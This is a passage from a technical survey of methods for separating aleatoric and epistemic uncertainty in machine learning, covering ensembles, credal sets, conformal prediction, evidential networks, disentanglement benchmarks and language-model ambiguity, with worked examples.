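Ensemble members can also agree too much. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, point out that members tend to cluster around the model that fits the data best. Other models might fit almost as well but predict differently. If an ordinary ensemble contains none of them, it will underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Members from the same model family can also share a bias, which their disagreement won't reveal.

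Shaker and Hüllermeier applied the entropy split to random forests in 2020. Each forest already consists of many decision trees, so they didn't have to train anything extra.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani connected it to Bayesian inference in 2016. If we leave dropout on when making predictions and run the same input 50 times, we get 50 slightly different probabilities and can treat them as an ensemble. This needs only one trained network, although each prediction takes 50 runs. But all 50 are variations on one solution, and their spread depends partly on how many units the designer chose to switch off.

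A Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. For numerical outcomes with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, the variance of a prediction at $x$ is

$$\sigma^2 = k(x,x) + \sigma_\epsilon^2 - k(x,X)\,(K + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}\, k(X,x),$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $K$ the kernel values for every pair of them. The noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the rest is epistemic.

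Suppose the learner has one record, the noise variance is 0.1, and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$ for two temperatures a distance $d$ apart. The epistemic part is 0.09 at the recorded temperature, 0.67 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. The aleatoric part is 0.1 everywhere. Epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as one would want, but the kernel determines how quickly. The outcomes $y$ don't appear in the formula, so a surprising outcome raises the uncertainty only if the learner re-estimates the kernel or the noise.

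Inverting the matrix takes the most computation. With the standard method, ten times as many records require about a thousand times as much computation. Yes-or-no outcomes also require approximations, because the exact formula does not apply to them.

### Credal sets

A credal set contains all the probability distributions that the learner regards as possible, without ranking them by likelihood. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually an interval $[a, b]$ for the probability of "yes". For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair has the interval [0.5, 0.5] for heads, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has [0, 1].

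One way to obtain such a set is to start from many priors instead of one and update each of them. The imprecise Dirichlet model does this for counts. If $k$ of $n$ similar machines failed, the probability that the next one fails lies in

$$\left[\frac{k}{n+s},\ \frac{k+s}{n+s}\right],$$

where $s$ sets how much weight the priors carry. With $s = 2$, the interval is [0, 1] before any records, [0.25, 0.75] after one failure in two machines, and about [0.45, 0.55] after ten failures in 20.

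That last interval shows how much the prediction depends on the prior, not how far the true chance of failure might be from one half. With 20 records, the true chance has a standard deviation of about 0.10 under each prior, which is more than the width of the interval.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman report Daniel Lassiter's objection that a learner who starts with the set of all possible priors may never learn. Some of those priors are so extreme that no finite amount of data moves them, so the interval would stay at [0, 1]. Choosing a smaller set solves this, but the line between allowed and forbidden priors is then somewhat arbitrary. Lassiter prefers to use a distribution over distributions instead.

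To make a decision, a learner can discard any outcome that is less probable than some other outcome under every distribution in the set. If the probability of failure lies in [0.55, 0.75], only failure remains, because every distribution makes it more probable than not. If the interval is [0.4, 0.6], both outcomes remain, and the learner can decline to choose.

Measuring the uncertainty of a credal set is harder. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) compares several proposals. The highest entropy of any distribution in the set can serve as a measure of total uncertainty, and the lowest as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, one can use the difference between the two or a generalized Hartley measure, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the width $b - a$ of the probability interval $[a, b]$.

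| Interval | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Difference | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| [0, 0.2] | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The highest entropy is 1 bit for both the fair coin and complete ignorance, so it doesn't reflect how much the learner knows. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy is about 25 times as large for the probability interval [0, 0.2] as for [0.4, 0.6], because entropy changes quickly near 0 and slowly near 0.5. Yet [0, 0.2] leaves no doubt about which outcome is more likely. The difference measures doubt about how random the outcome is, which isn't the same as doubt about its probability or about the best prediction.

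Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore propose another split for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\min(1-a,\ b) = \min(a,\ 1-b) + (b-a),$$

with total uncertainty on the left and the aleatoric and epistemic parts on the right. It gives 0.6 = 0.4 + 0.2 for [0.4, 0.6] and 0.2 = 0 + 0.2 for [0, 0.2]. For complete ignorance it gives 1 = 0 + 1. The zero doesn't mean that chance plays no role, only that the learner can't yet rule out a machine that always fails or never does.

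Experiments on nine datasets tested the measures using random forests of 100 trees that made no prediction for the most uncertain cases. Most measures performed well: accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the forest skipped more of the uncertain ones. The two clear exceptions were the difference between highest and lowest entropy, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and highest entropy minus width, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. This is a good reason to avoid measures obtained merely by subtracting one measure from another. These results don't show that the better measures separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because either kind can make a prediction wrong.

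Hüllermeier (2024), in *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, goes further and says that no additive split for credal sets makes all three measures behave well. He suggests giving aleatoric uncertainty as a range. This seems more honest than a single number, since someone who doesn't know the probability can't know exactly how random the outcome is. His measure of epistemic uncertainty is the largest extra loss a learner could incur by predicting with one distribution in the set when another is true. With squared error, this is 0.08 for both [0, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.6].

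### Degrees of plausibility

The method of Senge and colleagues combines sets and probabilities in another way. It grades each hypothesis by its normalized likelihood, which is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting hypothesis:

$$\pi_{\mathcal{H}}(h) = \frac{L(h)}{\sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} L(h')}.$$

The hypothesis that makes the data most probable gets a plausibility grade of 1, and one that makes the data half as probable gets 0.5. These grades don't have to sum to 1, so many hypotheses can be highly plausible at once.

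If $h(x)$ is the probability of failure under $h$, the hypothesis supports failure to the degree $\max(2h(x) - 1, 0)$. A probability of one half or less gives no support, and certainty gives full support. An outcome is plausible if at least one hypothesis is both plausible itself and strongly supports that outcome:

$$\pi(\text{fail}) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \min\big(\pi_{\mathcal{H}}(h),\ \max(2h(x)-1,\, 0)\big).$$

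The formula for survival has $1 - 2h(x)$ in place of $2h(x) - 1$. The two degrees of uncertainty are then

$$u_e = \min\big(\pi(\text{fail}), \pi(\text{survive})\big), \qquad u_a = 1 - \max\big(\pi(\text{fail}), \pi(\text{survive})\big).$$

Epistemic uncertainty is high when both outcomes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when neither is.

To see how this works, take the $n$ past machines most similar to the new one, treat them as having the same unknown chance of failure $\theta$, and suppose that half of them failed. The best hypothesis is $\theta = 0.5$, and the plausibility of any other is $(4\theta(1-\theta))^{n/2}$. Writing $s = 2\theta - 1$ for the support that $\theta$ gives to failure, this becomes $(1 - s^2)^{n/2}$. As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, the support grows and the plausibility shrinks, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal:

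$$(1-s^2)^{n/2} = s.$$

For two neighbours, $1 - s^2 = s$, so $s = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. By symmetry, survival and failure are equally plausible, so $u_e = s$ and $u_a = 1 - s$. For 20 neighbours, $s \approx 0.326$.

| Neighbours | Plausibility of failure | Plausibility of survival | Epistemic $u_e$ | Aleatoric $u_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, one failed | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
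| 20, ten failed | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.674 |
| 2, both failed | 1 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0 |

With no neighbours, all the uncertainty is epistemic. Under the entropy split with a uniform prior, only 0.28 of the 1 bit would be epistemic. As evenly split neighbours accumulate, $u_a$ rises towards 1 because it is a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, and more neighbours allow a higher bound. The outcome itself does not become more random. The epistemic degree falls slowly and is still 0.14 after 200 evenly split neighbours.

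Finding the most favourable hypothesis is easy here because there is only one unknown number, but for a complicated model it is a hard optimization problem. The grades are also relative to the best hypothesis, which always gets 1, even if every hypothesis in the family fits badly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest that unnormalized grades could reveal such a misfit.

### Likelihood-based sets for neural networks

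Löhr and colleagues adapt the same likelihood ratio to neural networks. They keep every model whose normalized likelihood is at least some threshold $\alpha$, and the predictions of these models form a credal set. In their example, a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the plausible chances of heads run from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 widens the range to about 0.49 to 0.70, which includes it. A lower threshold makes the set more likely to contain the truth but also less informative.

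For a neural network, one can't list all the models above the threshold $\alpha$. Löhr and colleagues instead train an ensemble and stop training each member at a different likelihood between $\alpha$ and the maximum. They also start different members from near-certainty in different classes, so the members disagree completely before training and any agreement has to come from the data. The members of an ordinary ensemble typically start by giving every class about the same probability, so they already agree before training.

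This method takes many training runs. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) used 20 networks for it and another 20 for a simpler method, which trains an ordinary ensemble and discards the members farthest from a representative prediction. Discarding 40% of the ensemble left 12 networks.

In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) compute an interval for each class's probability without retraining the model. Their method adds a number $t$ to the trained model's raw score for one class, which raises or lowers the probability of that class for every input. It finds the largest and smallest $t$ for which the normalized likelihood of the training data stays above $\alpha$, and the two resulting probabilities are the ends of the interval. The method needs only the model's outputs, so they could apply it to large pretrained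 models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. They report that it reduces computation by orders of magnitude.

The drawback of this saving is that the limits on $t$ depend on the training data but not on the new input, so two inputs with the same predicted probability for a class get the same interval for that class, even if one is unlike anything in the training data. If the limits are −0.3 and 0.3, a prediction of 0.5 becomes [0.43, 0.57], while a prediction of 0.99 becomes [0.987, 0.993]. The method therefore gives a narrow interval when a network is wrongly confident about an unfamiliar input.

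### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of outcomes and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

1. Set aside 19 past machines that the model did not train on.
2. Give each a nonconformity score, which measures how strange its outcome looks. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.
3. For a new machine, compute the score that each possible outcome would have. If the model predicts failure with probability 0.70, failure would score 0.30 and survival 0.70.
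4. Find each outcome's p-value, the share of all 20 scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. If eight old scores reach 0.30 and two reach 0.70, the p-values are 9/20 = 0.45 for failure and 3/20 = 0.15 for survival.
5. Choose an error rate $\epsilon$ and keep every outcome whose p-value is at least $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.10$ the set contains both outcomes, and with $\epsilon = 0.20$ it contains only failure.

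The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the machines carries no information. The new machine's true score is then equally likely to have any rank among all 20, so the true outcome's p-value falls below $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. This holds for any model and any score, though a poor model produces larger sets. But if the factory opens a new site with different machines, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

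What the method promises is marginal coverage:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $C(X)$ is the prediction set and the probability averages over machines. This says little about any particular machine. If 80% of machines are easy to predict and their sets are always right, the sets for the other 20% can be wrong half the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. Conditional coverage would require at least $1 - \epsilon$ for machines with any given description. The owner of a difficult machine would prefer that promise, but the basic method doesn't make it.

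A large conformal prediction set indicates high uncertainty, but not whether that uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose a model gives two machines a failure probability of 0.5. Its training data included a thousand machines like the first, half of which failed, and none like the second. Both outcomes have the same score for both machines, so the two prediction sets are identical. An unfamiliar machine can even get a set with only one outcome if the model wrongly gives that outcome a high probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that the role of the two kinds of uncertainty in conformal prediction is not immediately clear.

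Some related methods choose the set by its usefulness. One measure of usefulness gives 1 for the right outcome alone, 0.65 for a pair that contains it and 0 for a set that omits it. With two possible outcomes, the learner should then return both when the more probable one has a probability below 0.65. Most of these methods start from a single estimated distribution, so the size of the set mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

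A set of predicted classes can carry more information if the method also checks how familiar the input is. Hechtlinger and co-workers estimated how common inputs like the new one are within each class. Their method returns an empty set if the input is rare in every class, which indicates epistemic uncertainty, and several classes if it is common in more than one, which indicates aleatoric uncertainty. The hard parts are estimating how common inputs are, which typically takes a lot of data, and deciding how rare is too rare.

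### Choosing a method

If there is enough compute to train a neural network several times, a deep ensemble with the entropy or variance split is a sensible place to start. Conformal prediction can use the outputs of any of the other methods, so it can be combined with them.

| Method | What it returns | Does it separate the two kinds? | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version space | Every hypothesis that fits all the records | No aleatoric part | The input fully determines the outcome and the records contain no errors |
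| Gaussian process | A mean and a variance | Yes, if the kernel and noise level are right | Numerical outcomes and a modest amount of data |
| Deep ensemble | Several predictions | Yes, with the entropy or variance split | Several training runs are affordable |
| Dropout at prediction time | Many predictions from one network | Yes, with the same splits | Only one training run is affordable |
| Credal set from several priors | An interval of probabilities | Partly: a width, and bounds on aleatoric uncertainty | The choice of prior is in doubt |
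| Plausibility degrees (Senge and colleagues) | A degree of each kind | Yes, with aleatoric uncertainty as a lower bound | Few classes and a simple model |
| Decalibration (Hofman and colleagues) | An interval for each class | Partly: it can't flag an unfamiliar input | A large finished model that nobody can retrain |
| Conformal prediction | A set of outcomes | No | The user needs a guaranteed average error rate |

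## Checking that the two numbers measure different things

The entropy and variance splits give every prediction an aleatoric number and an epistemic number. Whether the numbers deserve these names is a separate question, which researchers have approached with both mathematics and experiments. (The worked numbers about coins, machines and invented questions below are our own calculations.)

### What a good measure would do

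Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that measures of uncertainty should have when a learner's beliefs form a second-order distribution. Apart from never being negative, the measures should behave as follows:

- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the probabilities.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are largest when the second-order distribution is uniform.
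- Spreading the distribution out around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty.
- Moving it closer to equal probabilities, without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty.
- Moving it without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Like the variance, mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy split, fails the second property. It is 0.28 bits for someone whose belief about a coin's chance of heads is uniform, but 1 bit, the maximum, for someone who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks both equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

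It also fails the last property. The paper compares a belief spread evenly over probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, and reports 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the difference is much smaller than reported. The property still fails, because an equally wide belief, spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, gives 0.068 bits.

The paper's claim that mutual information fails the third property seems to be a mistake. The property assumes a fixed mean, but the paper's example moves the mean from 0.70 to 0.50. When the mean is fixed, spreading the belief lowers the average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged, so mutual information, the difference between the two, can only rise.

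How much these failures matter depends on how the number is used. Under the logarithmic penalty, a forecast of 5% when the truth is 1% adds an average of 0.036 bits, while a forecast of 54% when the truth is 50%, also four points too high, adds only 0.005. A forecaster scored this way has good reason to want a measure that depends on where the probability lies between 0 and 1.

A more basic problem is that the aleatoric number averages entropy over the learner's beliefs, so it changes as those beliefs change. For example, a fair coin's true aleatoric uncertainty is always 1 bit, but the estimate of a learner that starts with a uniform prior changes as it sees more tosses.

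| Tosses | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2, one head | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 20, ten heads | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 100, 50 heads | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The aleatoric estimate rises by more than a third even though the coin does not change and the Bayesian calculation is exact. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that any additive split can avoid this problem. If total and epistemic uncertainty start at the same maximum, as seems right for a learner that knows nothing, then aleatoric uncertainty must start at zero. They suggest treating total minus epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

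### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the confusion starts with the terminology. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the test data, the average entropy of an ensemble's members, and the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions given unlimited data. These four quantities can be equal in special cases but generally differ.

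Their alternative is to start from a decision. If action $a$ leads to a loss $\ell(a, z)$ when the outcome is $z$, the uncertainty of a belief $p$ is the expected loss of the best action:

$$h[p] = \min_a E_{z \sim p}[\ell(a, z)].$$

This is the variance for squared loss and the entropy for logarithmic loss, but other losses can give different answers. In the factory example, a missed failure costs 20 and a needless repair costs 1. For a machine with a 10% chance of failure, the expected loss is 0.9 for repairing and 2 for waiting, so the uncertainty is 0.9, the lower of the two. For a machine with a 50% chance, the uncertainty is only 0.5, because the repair is less likely to be wasted. Entropy is higher for the second machine, so it ranks the two in the opposite order.

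The reducible part is the amount by which we expect this uncertainty to fall if the learner receives $m$ more records:

$$h[p_n] - E\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

Here $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ records, and the expectation is over the records that the factory would actually collect. The answer depends on the loss, on how the model learns, and on how people choose the data. Letting $m$ grow without limit gives a split into reducible and irreducible parts. Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to estimate the fall for a realistic $m$, because data is always finite.

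Even that requires an approximation, because we don't know what the new records will show and have to simulate them with the current model. Mutual information similarly estimates how far the entropy of the prediction would fall with unlimited data, using only the learner's current beliefs.

One of their examples is a learner who estimates the bias of a coin that is in fact fair. Suppose she starts with a uniform belief and the first toss lands heads. She now gives heads a probability of 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Mutual information is 0.197 bits, which suggests that further tosses would lower the entropy to 0.721 bits. Instead, they would raise it to 1 bit as she learns that the coin is fair, so the estimated change has the wrong sign.

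The formula is correct, in that its estimate is right on average over all the coins she considers possible, weighted by her beliefs. But she has only one coin, and when she has little data her beliefs are a poor guide to it.

Mutual information can still be useful for choosing what to observe next. For a learner with a uniform belief, the first toss reduces the entropy of her belief about the bias by 0.28 bits whichever way it lands, which equals the mutual information. Active learning usually adds a few labels at a time, so this short-run gain is the relevant one. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing data by mutual information worked better than choosing by entropy, even though entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They add that targeting the predictions of interest, rather than the model's parameters, can work even better.

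*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) shows roughly how much a perfect measure would help, using images whose exact epistemic uncertainty was available. Choosing images to label by their epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy with the same number of labels, and reached the same intermediate performance with 47.8% fewer labels. Real projects have only estimates of epistemic uncertainty, so the benefit should be smaller.

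### Networks that predict their own ignorance

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution without an ensemble. For a yes-or-no outcome, it might output two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, which define a distribution over the probability $\theta$ with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the distribution gets narrower as $a + b$ grows. With $a = b = 1$, the distribution is uniform. With $a = b = 11$, it matches the belief of a Bayesian who started from a uniform prior and saw 10 of 20 machines fail.

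This approach is attractive because it needs only one network and one run per prediction. But training is difficult because the records contain outcomes, not second-order distributions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 and 2023 that minimizing a loss on those outcomes doesn't train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty accurately.

The problem appears with either of two natural losses. One scores the mean prediction, $-\log_2 E[\theta_y]$, where $\theta_y$ is the probability of the outcome that occurred. If half of the machines with a given description failed, then $a = b = 1$, $a = b = 10$ and $a = b = 1000$ all have a loss of 1 bit, so training with this loss does not move the network towards the right amount of spread.

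The other averages the loss over the distribution, $E[-\log_2 \theta_y]$. The same three distributions now have losses of 1.44, 1.04 and just over 1.00 bits. The loss keeps falling as the distribution narrows, so the network minimizes it by putting all the probability on a chance of one half, even if the training data include only two such machines.

A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution. Let $p$ be the share of similar machines that failed and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Using natural logarithms, the network minimizes

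$$E\big[-p \ln\theta - (1-p)\ln(1-\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

where $Q$ is its second-order distribution and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $Q$ is from uniform. The minimum is at $a = 1 + p/\lambda$ and $b = 1 + (1-p)/\lambda$. With $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, both are 6. That is the correct belief for someone with a uniform prior and ten records, but the network reports it after two records or after two thousand. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ has taken the place of the amount of data.

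To get this right, $1/\lambda$ would have to equal the number of relevant records, which differs between inputs. Posterior networks, a 2020 variant by Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, partly address this by estimating how densely the training data cover the area around each input, so they depend on the quality of that estimate.

Another approach is to change the data. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) trains a model on two independent outcomes for each input. A learner who knows that a coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4. If she instead has a uniform belief about the coin's bias, she gives it 1/3, because a first head is evidence that the coin favors heads. The true outcomes are independent given the input, so any correlation the model predicts between them must come from its epistemic uncertainty.

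In a test on artificial data, a model trained on one outcome per input couldn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. With two outcomes per input, raising the noise level didn't change the epistemic estimate, although the two estimates may still have been correlated far from most of the data. The method suits problems where the measurement can be repeated, such as by asking a second radiologist to label the same scan. It doesn't help when only one outcome can be observed, as when a factory can record only one failure per machine.

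### How closely the two estimates agree

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and 18 of them on the much larger ImageNet. They applied the entropy split to the twelve methods that produce second-order distributions. For nearly all of these, ranking the images by aleatoric estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by epistemic estimate.

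The two estimates could be highly correlated even if they measure different things, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data than clear ones, so a good model should know less about them. Using a different split, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a much lower correlation between two separate estimators, the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation.

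The low correlation calls for caution, because the Mahalanobis method was trained on the same type and severity of image corruption used to test it on unfamiliar inputs. Its advantage in that test disappeared when the corruption was more severe. A low correlation also proves little by itself, since a random number would be uncorrelated with any other measure.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that nobody can split the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. It points out that aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and also at predicting where human labellers disagree. This is largely the same evidence, and Kirchhof worked on both papers, so it isn't an independent replication.

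Results from other fields are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty and still found high correlations between them. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which tracks objects in video, found almost no correlation. Its aleatoric estimate was higher for poorly located objects, while its epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the model got larger, so the two at least responded to different things.

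| Study | Setting | Correlation of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | ImageNet, entropy split, 12 methods | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, entropy split, 11 of 12 methods | At least 0.93 |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | ImageNet, two separate estimators | 0.15 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* | Wildfire danger, highest of several models | 0.91 |
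| *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* | Object tracking | 0.01 to 0.08 in size |

### Changing one kind at a time

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to using correlation as the test. If the true uncertainties go together in a dataset, good estimates of them must go together too. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, and watching both estimates.

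They retrained models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty, and separately shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. An estimate should follow the model's error rate when its own kind changes, and ignore it when the other kind does. Their score averages four departures from this ideal:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(|\rho_{a,\text{noise}} - 1| + |\rho_{e,\text{data}} - 1| + |\rho_{a,\text{data}}| + |\rho_{e,\text{noise}}|\big),$$

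where $\rho_{a,\text{noise}}$ is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the error rate as the noise varies, and so on. A perfect pair scores 0. If someone used total uncertainty for both estimates, and it followed the error rate perfectly in both experiments, all four correlations would be 1 and the score would be 0.5. That gives a useful point of comparison, because such a pair separates nothing.

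On four datasets, deep ensembles with the entropy split averaged 0.434. A Bayesian network that randomly perturbs its weights had the best (lowest) average, 0.363. Another split, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class's raw score, averaged between 0.507 and 0.729, worse than using total uncertainty for both numbers.

De Jong and colleagues trained a deep ensemble from scratch on ImageNet, and the entropy split did well for only one of the two estimates. Label noise had almost no effect on the epistemic estimate (correlation 0.015), but when only the amount of data changed, the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the error rate had an absolute value of 0.947. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble that started from pretrained weights scored 0.545, much worse than the 0.332 for one trained from scratch, and both of its unwanted correlations were above 0.9.

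This doesn't refute Mucsányi and colleagues, who started from pretrained networks and compared individual images, whereas de Jong and colleagues averaged over a whole test set. One estimate can respond correctly on average and still rank the images in almost the same order as the other. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score for a dataset doesn't guarantee good separation in each case.

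Their test may also be too strict. The aleatoric estimate in the coin table rises with the number of tosses even though the learner makes no mistake, which would worsen her score. Correlation also doesn't measure how large the changes are, so a rise from 0.500 to 0.506 can affect the score as much as one from 0.5 to 1.

How an epistemic estimate should respond to noise also depends on the measure. Suppose a learner has records of 100 similar machines. If noise raises the number of recorded failures from 10 to 50, the standard deviation of her belief about the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.05, because rates near one half are harder to estimate. The mutual information stays at 0.007 bits. So a variance-based epistemic estimate should rise somewhat, but the epistemic part of the entropy split shouldn't be expected to.

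Experiments disagree about whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls as the training set grows. It fell in three of four cases tested by Wimmer and colleagues, but usually rose in tests by de Jong and colleagues. Training time may explain part of the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes through the data when there was less of it, because a barely trained network gives vague predictions that look like aleatoric uncertainty.

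More recent results on how the two estimates respond to added training data are somewhat encouraging. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusts an ensemble to calibrate both estimates better. As the training set grew, its epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets in one version and five of six in another, while its aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic fall.

### Questions with more than one right answer

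The distinction is harder to apply to language models, because people often judge a model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. The answers can vary because the model doesn't know or because the question has several good answers.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Georgia. A model that knows about both the country and the US state might answer Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half. After we group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Tbilisi" and "It's Tbilisi", the entropy is 1 bit. A model that is guessing evenly between two cities on a clear question also has an entropy of 1 bit. If the user explains which Georgia she means, the first model's entropy falls to zero, but clarifying the other question would not lower the second model's entropy.

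Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a clarification $C$ as an experiment, so the ambiguity of a question $x$ is the expected fall in the entropy of the answer $Y$:

$$H(Y \mid x) - E_C\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big].$$

This gives 1 bit for the Georgia question and 0 for the guess. It also works when both kinds of uncertainty are present. If the model names the right capital 90% of the time for each Georgia, and a different wrong city for each the other 10%, the total is 1.469 bits. Clarifying which Georgia is meant removes 1 bit, and the remaining 0.469 bits reflect the model's uncertainty about the capital.

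They use the formula to classify earlier methods. Zhang and Choi (2023) wanted a score that predicts how much a clarification would help, but they measured the entropy of the answers averaged over simulated readings of the question, which is 1 bit in both of the simple cases above. Hou et al. (2024) measured the difference and found that it detected ambiguous questions better than total uncertainty. Kobalczyk et al. (2025) pick the clarifying question with the largest expected reduction in entropy, though they define ambiguity separately from the model.

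Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that a separate definition is unnecessary, because a question is ambiguous only for someone who has to interpret it. Varying the clarifications measures ambiguity, and varying the model's parameters measures the model's lack of knowledge. However, the language model usually generates the clarifications too, which weakens this approach. If the US state never appeared in the model's training data, the model will simulate only one reading, and the formula will give 0 bits for a question that most Americans would find ambiguous.

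Not all variation needs reducing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a user who requests a post announcing a postdoctoral position. The drafts may differ in length and tone, and it could be worth asking about the audience or the deadline, but two good drafts can open with different lines. Entropy doesn't measure which differences matter to the user, so the loss has to come from her.

The standard noise test also gives unexpected results when a model learns from examples in its prompt. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) randomly corrupted the answers in these examples but left the final question clean. The aleatoric estimate rose in proportion to the noise. The epistemic estimate also rose, by an amount that depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. A rise in both seems reasonable, since corrupted examples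 give the model less information about the rule it has to infer, but the paper treats the result as slightly surprising and as a sign that earlier findings about separating the two kinds may not carry over.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the word "epistemic" with their wider definition, while Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop both "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The proposals are more similar than they sound, because both measure an expected fall in uncertainty and both depend on what information the system can get. For a chatbot that can ask questions, the most useful output is probably a separate number for the expected benefit of each action, such as asking the user or searching for a document.

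### A checking procedure

Anyone who can retrain a model can check its estimates before relying on them.

1. Add label noise. Ordinary image datasets contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty, according to *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), so someone has to put it in. Change the labels of, say, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training examples at random and leave the inputs alone, because blurring the images could also make them unfamiliar. The aleatoric estimate should rise on a clean test set and the epistemic one should rise much less.
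2. Repeat this with noise in only two classes. The others then serve as a control. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), swapping 15% of the labels between two classes of DNA sequences raised the uncertainty estimate for those classes by a factor of 16 to 64, but it also rose several-fold for the untouched classes.
3. Remove data. Retrain on 5%, 25% and 50% of the examples, keep the balance of the classes, and train for more passes on the smaller sets. The epistemic estimate should rise as the data shrink, and the aleatoric one should change little.
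4. Compare sizes as well as directions. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate under label noise by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. If noise raises them from 0.10 to 0.12 and from 0.20 to 0.40, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio near 1 means that noise affects both about equally.
5. Try unfamiliar inputs. The epistemic estimate should usually be higher for them than for ordinary test cases. The inputs must be of a kind that nobody used to tune the method, given what happened with the Mahalanobis method.
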